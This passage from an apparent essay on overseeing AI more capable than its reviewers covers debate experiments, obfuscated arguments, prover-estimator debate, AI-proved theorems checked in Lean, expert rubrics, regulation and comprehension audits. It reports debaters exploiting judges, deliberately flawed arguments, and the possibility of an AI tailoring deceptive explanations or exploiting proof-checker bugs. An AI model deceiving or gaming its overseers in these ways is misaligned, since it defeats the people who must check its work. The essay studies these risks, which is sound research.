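*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when AI judges benefit. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the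 critic made no difference.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's view without checking it. These differences are a plausible explanation for the results, but it needs more testing because there were only five pairings and the three successful ones also used the most capable models.

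One of the judges that benefited, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone. But each puzzle comes with worked examples, so the judge could check a specific objection to a solution against them even when it couldn't find a solution itself. A lay person judging a dispute about a drug interaction has no such examples to check against.

### Larger gaps in ability

Debate has to keep working as the debaters become much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied this with AI models only. Engels, Baek and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in 11. They measured general ability using ratings from a website where people vote on which chatbot gives the better answer.

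In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may have known more of the answers, so the experiment can't show whether they were better at evaluating arguments.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how well oversight would work as a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. Using trends from their experiments and the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points. The estimates for the other three kinds of oversight they tested were between 9.4% and 13.5%,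 and all four kinds did worse across larger gaps.

If companies use debate for training, human judges face the further risk that a model rewarded for winning could learn which mistakes they make. The debaters in the experiments with people followed instructions to argue, but had no practice at persuading these particular judges. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, training on debates improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. Judges who know little about the subject would probably be easier to exploit.

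### Critiques without a debate

A full debate may be unnecessary. Judges did about as well when Elasky and colleagues cut the debate to the proposed solution and the critic's first response. An organisation could try this with human reviewers by having one AI answer and another write a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The AI critics also sometimes reported problems that did not exist. A programmer can run the code to check whether a reported bug is real, but someone who can't program has to choose between trusting the critic and trusting the original answer.

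Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise. How useful critiques remain therefore depends on whether they improve faster than the work becomes harder to criticise.

### What a debate judge still has to know

A debate judge, like Goldman's novice, must choose between two experts, but lacks most of the evidence that Goldman recommended using. Both debaters are usually copies of the same model, with the same past record, abilities and interest in winning, so the judge must choose between them on their arguments alone.

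One of Carro and colleagues' debates was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement argued that a ban had restricted an existing market, and cited Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject that reply at once, but one who hasn't sees two confident accounts that can't both be true. Judges weren't allowed to look anything up in the experiment, but in ordinary oversight a quick search would settle the matter.

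Debate can reduce a question about aviation policy to a question about whether one aircraft existed. The judge needs to know enough to see that the answer depends on this fact, and must either know the fact or have a reliable way to check it. For many factual disputes, an educated person with access to good sources could probably do this. Judging is much harder when the debaters agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean, such as whether a shadow on a scan suggests cancer. It may be impossible when the argument is so long that nobody can find the flaw.

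Breaking the argument into smaller pieces helps only if the judge can assess each piece. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each extra check makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In an invented example, a knowledgeable reviewer has a 50% chance of passing a false claim on each check and a 95% chance of passing a true one. If the checks are independent and a claim must pass five, this reviewer accepts 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones. A beginner whose chances are 80% and 85% accepts 33% of false claims and 44% of true ones. The beginner already rejects most true claims, and adding checks would make them reject more claims of both kinds.

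No experiment described here had experts and novices judge the same debates, so we don't know how much knowledge is enough. The nearest comparison is between judges in Carro and colleagues' debate group who began with a true general belief about the topic and those who began with a false one. Before the debate, 62% of judges with a true belief and 20% of those with a false one chose the right specific statement. Afterwards, 70% and 44% did. The debate reduced the gap from 42 points to 26, but judges who began with a false belief still did worse than chance.

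## Oversight when the AI is more competent than every reviewer

In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, human judges were less accurate than good AI models answering alone. A reviewer who knows less than the AI can still improve on its answers, but only by being very selective about which ones to reject.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

On a yes/no task, a reviewer's accuracy is p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w), where r and w are again the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. This is higher than p, the AI's own accuracy, if

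(1 − p)(1 − w) > p(1 − r)

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer spoils a right answer. Rearranging gives

(1 − w) / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p)

To improve on the AI's accuracy, a reviewer must reject wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate of right ones if the AI is 80% accurate, 19 times if it is 95% accurate and 99 times if it is 99% accurate. The radiologists who saw both right and wrong advice on chest X-rays rejected about 50% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 5. At that ratio, if they always found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, they would improve on an AI that was right up to 83% of the time but do worse than a more accurate one.

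As with the hotel reviews, people who are less accurate than the AI can meet this condition only by rejecting answers rarely and for good reasons, not whenever they disagree. Suppose a reviewer finds a decisive flaw, such as a contradiction, in 10% of wrong answers but wrongly objects to only one in 2,000 right answers. The reviewer is then 200 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which is enough to improve on an AI that is 99% accurate, but only to 99.05%.

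Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio is ten times smaller. It can fall further if rejecting an answer only triggers another check. Suppose that check costs k and always finds the right answer, and that an error nobody catches costs L. The reviewer then saves money if

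(1 − w) / (1 − r) > [p / (1 − p)] × [k / (L − k)]

| AI accuracy | Required ratio, equal costs | Missed error costs 10 times a false alarm | Rejection triggers a check costing 1% of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99.9 | 10.1 |

Where the required ratio is below 1, rejecting answers at random is better than accepting all of them, so the organisation shouldn't use the AI's answers unchecked. One example from the bottom rows is an AI that is 99% accurate, where each error costs $5,000 and each check costs $50. A reviewer with the radiologists' rates would flag 104 of 1,000 answers, five of them wrong. Checking those 104 answers would cost $5,200 and prevent $25,000 of damage, although the same reviewer would lower accuracy by overruling the AI directly.

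This makes oversight by less competent people look feasible, but it assumes that someone can do the second check. If the AI is better than every available person, passing the case to a senior colleague may not help. The check then has to rely on something other than a person's judgement of the answer, such as an experiment or a program that verifies proofs.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

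Some researchers doubt that any amount of training would let people check a system more competent than every reviewer. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision. He also argues from data compression that a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant to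 the decision. But there are fewer short sequences of symbols than long ones, so no method can shorten every sequence without losing information.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation might be too long or complex for any person to understand. Yampolskiy compares the gap between people and a superintelligent AI to that between small children and adults, who often give children simplified or false explanations. An AI could do the same to its overseers, tailoring each explanation to what that overseer would believe.

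The argument requires a completely accurate account of how the system reached its decision, but an overseer usually needs to know only whether the answer is right, as with the factors of 8,051. The compression argument also proves only that some sequences can't be shortened, and those may not include the decisions that matter to people. Yampolskiy considers having an AI make only decisions it can explain, but objects that those decisions would be worse. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly worse advice if its physicians could check it.

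What remains of the argument is still serious. Some right answers may have no justification short and familiar enough for a person to check.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Splitting a long justification into small steps lets a person check each step separately, but they may still be unable to find a fatal error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

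Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes designed to be hard to factor. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. The opponent can run a quick test that proves the number has factors but doesn't reveal them, so the opponent knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. If the debater splits each claim into smaller ranges, the opponent faces the same difficulty.

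Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice, because a judge could see that the quick test is easier to verify than a search for factors. In the physics arguments, the judge had no such clue. To build an argument of this kind, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and repeats the process. The argument ends up resting on several false claims, and neither debater knows which claims are false.

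If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the reviewer, because every step they check is sound and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere else.

Barnes and Christiano also explain why expert knowledge is hard to turn into steps a lay person can check. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a lay person in a reasonable time. They use concepts that shorten the argument, and they trust those concepts partly because of experience. A dermatologist who judges an asymmetrical mole harmless may be relying on thousands of earlier moles that can't be written out as steps. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had already made about 30 claims with less than half of the steps written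 out.

### Debate without having to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without locating the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller ones. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover named the right direction.

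Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for an argument that would have won an ordinary debate.

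Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete on average with a dishonest prover without vastly more computation. Their proven bound on that computation grows at least eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover has to break its argument down a few claims at a time.

An honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely overturn the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold,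 ρ is 100.

A true answer loses if its only available justification is unstable. That is safe, but people then can't use the answer. The guarantee also applies to the average question rather than to each one, and it relies on people judging the final small claims correctly. It is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so experiments still have to show whether real models behave this way. Although specialists wrote the proof, an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

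### What experts can learn from a stronger system

Another response is to make reviewers more competent by having them learn from the AI. The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that represent chess ideas. They kept the ideas that another AI could learn and that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions illustrating these ideas before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and all four improved.

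The grandmasters' improvement is an achievement, since they were already at the limit of human skill. But Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. It had only four players and no group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers also discarded ideas that another AI couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could master. The players learned to find AlphaZero's moves, which is a different skill from noticing when a move is a mistake. Nobody tested weaker players, so we don't know whether people below world-champion level would benefit.

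The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. For HealthBench, a 2025 test that grades AI answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, OpenAI asked physicians to improve on its models' answers. They improved answers from autumn 2024 models but, on average, not those from April 2025 models. Models released since then are considerably stronger. However, the average could hide cases where a physician removed a rare and dangerous error, which is what an overseer most needs to do. Rewriting an answer is also a broader task than deciding whether to reject it.

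### Who reviewed the proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many problems that the best mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The AI systems' proofs are the clearest case so far of people having to review work they could not have produced.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an OpenAI model what one component of the proof achieved, it combined claims scattered throughout the paper into a sensible answer. The explanation helped, but she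 had to know what such a component should achieve before she could ask the question and judge the answer.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes/no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its system had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The main outside readers were Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August. They had the full proof for a few weeks at most before the announcement, and within days of the announcement they had written a shorter exposition for other specialists.

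Aaronson had not yet understood the AI's proof of his own conjecture when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed the proof because a computer had checked it and experts had gone through it, and he added that he was no longer an expert on the conjecture. Goldman's novice also relies on the agreement of other experts, so even the person who posed a problem can end up in the novice's position.

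The reviewers of the other two results also started with deep knowledge. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, were still reviewing OpenAI's work on 1 November, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By 28 November there was an elementary proof, which Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes. Proving a result again by a simpler route is a better check than reading the original proof, because a mistake in the original is unlikely to carry over.

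OpenAI's other October result was that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, within about five weeks. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work that the proof relied on.

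All these reviewers were among the people best placed to understand the results, and some had spent years on the same problem. This suggests that weeks were enough largely because they had done most of their learning beforehand, though nobody tested whether less knowledgeable reviewers would have failed.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Unlike physicians and lawyers, these reviewers also had help from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Proofs in Lean are precise enough that a small program, called the kernel, can verify every step. Readers no longer have to search a 1,000-step proof for a hidden flaw, because the kernel will find it.

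The benefit of checking a proof in Lean grows with the proof's length. When an Anthropic researcher used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean version had 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 12 years to read it. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that researchers have retracted several AI results that came without a Lean proof, but none that came with one.

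People had struggled with the same task. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein thought they had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson writes in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew their paper after another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found what looked like a fatal flaw in a single lemma.

The proof checker's kernel has to be trustworthy. Aaronson notes that bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks an AI trying to deceive people could almost certainly exploit such a bug. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers makes such a bug harder to exploit. Deciding whether to trust the checker takes knowledge of proof software, which many excellent mathematicians don't have.

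A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) made this point the day after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved. Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. For instance, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a theorem about a − b may not mean what it appears to mean when a and b are natural numbers. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them is much less work, but it still takes someone who knows the subject.

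The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good example. It concerns the influence of a bit on the value of a polynomial, which PSI's announcement describes in one place as the average change when the bit flips, and in another as the average of the squared change. For the polynomial

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

the influence of bit 4 is 0.5 by the first definition and 0.25 by the second. A specialist knows that the difference is harmless here. The conjecture requires only that some bit's influence be at least a fixed power of a certain quantity, and when the changes are never larger than 1, a bound of that kind on one measure gives a bound of the same kind on the other. A beginner who compared the formal statement with the description could see that they differed but not whether it mattered. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian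 news report, the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. It also names Jim Halverson as having rechecked the proof, but he co-led the project, so his check was not independent.

People can also misread what a correct statement implies, and the message that a proof has passed doesn't show the limits of the result. After PSI's announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The Yang–Mills result settles only half of a famous prize problem. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, so it has no practical use in the near term.

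Machine checking protects reviewers from their own expectations. For decades, the main question about multiplying large tables of numbers was what exponent describes how the work grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. Many experts would have rejected that answer if they had judged it by what they already believed. Experts can sometimes resist wrong advice because they already know the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer to an open problem.

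### Fields without a proof checker

Medicine has tests that don't depend on the reviewer's opinion, though no program can confirm that a treatment is right for a particular patient, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of "right". A biopsy, for example, can usually settle whether a mole is melanoma. A physician who is less accurate than the AI can still help by deciding when to order one, since rejecting the AI's answer only triggers a further check. This approach works less well for choosing a treatment, because the outcome may take years to appear and nobody can observe what a different treatment would have done for the same patient.

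In law, software can confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but it can't determine whether the case governs the dispute, and experienced lawyers may disagree about that.

AI research falls in between. Suppose an AI claims that a new training method makes models more honest, and supplies its code and results. Other researchers can rerun the code, which resembles running a proof checker. But they still have to decide whether the test measures honesty or only the appearance of honesty, just as a mathematician has to decide whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. This is likely to be harder than in mathematics, where definitions are precise and specialists mostly agree on them.

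Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to prove mathematical claims in Lean and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Debate should suit a conclusion based on dozens of drug trials, because the conclusion can hold even if a few of the trials are bad. It would help less with a diagnosis that depends on a single faint shadow on a scan, because a small error in judging the shadow could change the diagnosis, and someone with training would still have to make the final judgement.

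### Expert-written criteria for AI judges

If experts can't review every answer, they can write criteria for what a good answer must contain and have an AI judge apply them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of AI answers, chosen so that the worse answer often looked better. People wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. AI judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with these criteria than with criteria the judges wrote themselves.

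That is a large gap, but many of the criteria, such as including rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people, required common sense more than specialist training. The experiment shows that people can still contribute to judging AI answers, but gives little evidence about how much subject knowledge they need. The judges included smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may be narrower for the best models now.

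Subject expertise plays a larger part in the method described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026). Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds AI judges of this kind. They interviewed senior practitioners about actual AI answers, asking which details had shaped their judgement and what would have changed it. They then used the interviews to write detailed standards. Other experts applied the standards to a set of answers, and the researchers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those experts' labels.

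The method has been tested on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed well on what type of source an answer cited (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and less well on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). The AI judge matched the experts' final labels about as well as one could hope, given how often the experts disagreed with each other.

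Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own standards for source quality. The agents saw examples but none of the experts' labels, and could revise their work once.

| Measure | Judge with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation with experts) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (agreement beyond chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
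| Ranking whole answers (correlation with experts) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone can't close the gap. But the comparison favors the experts, because they also decided what counted as a bad source. Their definition included commercial content, informal sources and state-controlled outlets, and the agents had to guess it, so part of the gap comes from the experts knowing the criteria. To measure the value of expertise, the researchers would need to give other judges standards written by non-experts, along with the same labels to learn from. Even with the expert standards, the judge's ranking of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely. The researchers have not yet reported results on factual accuracy, which matters most for catching an AI's errors.

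Expert-written criteria also carry over the experts' mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among experts is not the same as truth, and that another panel might have set different standards. This problem grows as the AI overtakes the people who wrote the criteria. If computer scientists had written a marking scheme for the matrix problem a year earlier, many would have given credit for an exponent of 2, and an AI judge using that scheme would have marked the right answer wrong. An organisation that uses such judges should have experts re-examine a criterion when a strong AI keeps failing it, because the criterion may be wrong.

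## Setting and testing a minimum level of understanding

Before an organisation relies on someone to oversee an AI, it has to decide whether that person knows enough. It could accept a qualification such as a medical licence, ask the person to explain the work, or test whether they catch mistakes. Existing law relies mainly on qualifications and training, and leaves organisations to decide how much knowledge is enough.

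### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, deals with overseers' knowledge in three articles. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

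Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

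Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum level of subject knowledge. Suppose a clinic has a general practitioner oversee an AI that diagnoses skin cancer. Article 14 concerns what the practitioner can learn about the AI, which is AI literacy. The "necessary competence" in Article 26 could include knowledge of skin disease, but the act doesn't say how much or how the clinic should test it. The European Commission has to write guidelines on applying both articles, and these could be more specific.

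An American rule on medical software is closer to a test of whether an explanation is usable. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The software must meet four conditions. One is that its developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

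The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how developers can meet this condition. They should describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out anything missing. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because professionals are unlikely to have time for a review. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify however good its explanations are, so the exemption would not cover the X-ray and skin-image tools in most of the experiments described here.

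The guidance defines a health professional by licence, registration or certification, which covers physicians, dentists, practical nurses and speech therapists. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended user and provide information that this user can understand, but it expects them to test that understanding with users only "in some cases". It doesn't ask them to measure how many of the software's wrong recommendations users catch. A developer could therefore follow all of the guidance and still sell software whose errors most of its users accept.

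Some other laws do require people to be tested directly. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators must pass a licensing examination. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that such examinations cover systems built on well-understood principles, whereas nobody fully understands why AI models behave as they do.

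### A minimum level of comprehension

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that institutions should specify what a person in each role must still understand when an AI does much of the work. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, oversight becomes a formality because people can no longer tell whether they should approve the AI's answers.

The threshold has three components. Verification is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps in an answer that reads well. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when the AI fails or misleads. Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and then stopping or passing the case on. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another.

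An institution would apply this to a job by listing what people must understand, choosing checks they take without AI, and describing what failure would look like. Software engineers might diagnose bugs that an examiner has planted or trace the cause of a past incident. Clinicians might review patient charts with inserted errors, list possible diagnoses, or decide what to do when evidence is incomplete. The checks exclude AI because people using it may only be repeating its explanation. If people fail, Lin and colleagues recommend changing how those people work with the AI, narrowing their role, or giving the responsibility to someone else, so that they aren't blamed for decisions they can't assess.

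The proposal gives no pass marks, and there is little evidence for a threshold. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly once understanding falls too low. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced of three groups of radiologists did far better than the other two when the AI was wrong. Three groups are too few to show whether performance rises suddenly or gradually with experience. If the rise is gradual, there is no natural minimum, and an institution has to choose one by weighing the harm from errors against the cost of better reviewers.

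Requiring reconstruction also seems too strict for some tasks. A person can check the factors of 8,051 without being able to find them, and in autumn 2026 mathematicians accepted proofs they could not have produced. An institution that required reconstruction would have to disqualify its reviewers from the cases where the AI is furthest ahead of them, even if they could reliably check its answers. The requirement makes more sense where the only check is a person's own judgement, as with many medical decisions.

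### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for AI companies, in which the people who approve AI-written code would have to explain it to an independent examiner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the people who approve that code may not know what it does.

The auditors need a specialist's technical knowledge, and they start by learning the company's systems. They then follow its research and pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They might pick it at random, because it is important, or because there are signs that nobody read it closely. They prepare their questions without telling the people responsible for the work, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

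The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or answer questions. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, and the team must show that they understood the work when they approved it. The depth required varies by topic.

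| Depth required | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's inner workings, root causes of its behaviour |

For topics in the last row, nobody has to know more than is known in the field. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap means a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing the work and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it, including internal releases. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

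Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software leaves out any test run that stopped early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version with an unfinished run could therefore have been promoted, and nobody there knows whether one was. Colleagues had reviewed every change to this code, and all the usual indicators looked healthy.

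Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if f is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The audits are therefore suited to discovering that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but they would miss most isolated gaps.

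### Volume and difficulty

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They support their claim that review is already thinning with an analysis of 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

By the end of that period, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as in 2024. But reviewers made fewer comments per line of code. The rate was about four per 1,000 lines in early 2024, and by June 2026 it had fallen to 46% of that level for changes with no sign of AI use and to 36% for changes with signs of it. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed by a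 person fell from about half to below 30%.

Based on these figures, reviewers appear to be spreading a similar amount of attention over more code. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line attracts 36% to 46% as many comments, the total number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This calculation is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different groups of contributors. The lower rate could also have harmless causes. The line counts include automatically generated files, AI tools may fix small faults before a person looks, and reviewers can read code carefully without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling rate as a reason for auditors to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has declined.

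The study didn't measure how difficult the code was, so it can't show that volume becomes a problem before difficulty does. In mathematics, both became problems at the same time when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a paper that even a specialist could not read without AI help. Sampling lets a few auditors deal with volume, but it doesn't help with difficulty, because if no expert can follow a piece of work, the auditors can't judge whether the team's explanation of it is right.

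### Explaining a system and catching its errors

A team can understand its work and still miss an error in it. In another of the invented examples, an engineer notices that a score on one test has changed by six points. The engineer repeats the test with a different random seed on a different machine, gets a normal score and reports only that one. Changing the seed and machine doesn't show that the first score was wrong, and when questioned, the engineer admits having no good reason to exclude it. The team still passes, because it can describe what it did and recognises the flaw once an auditor raises it.

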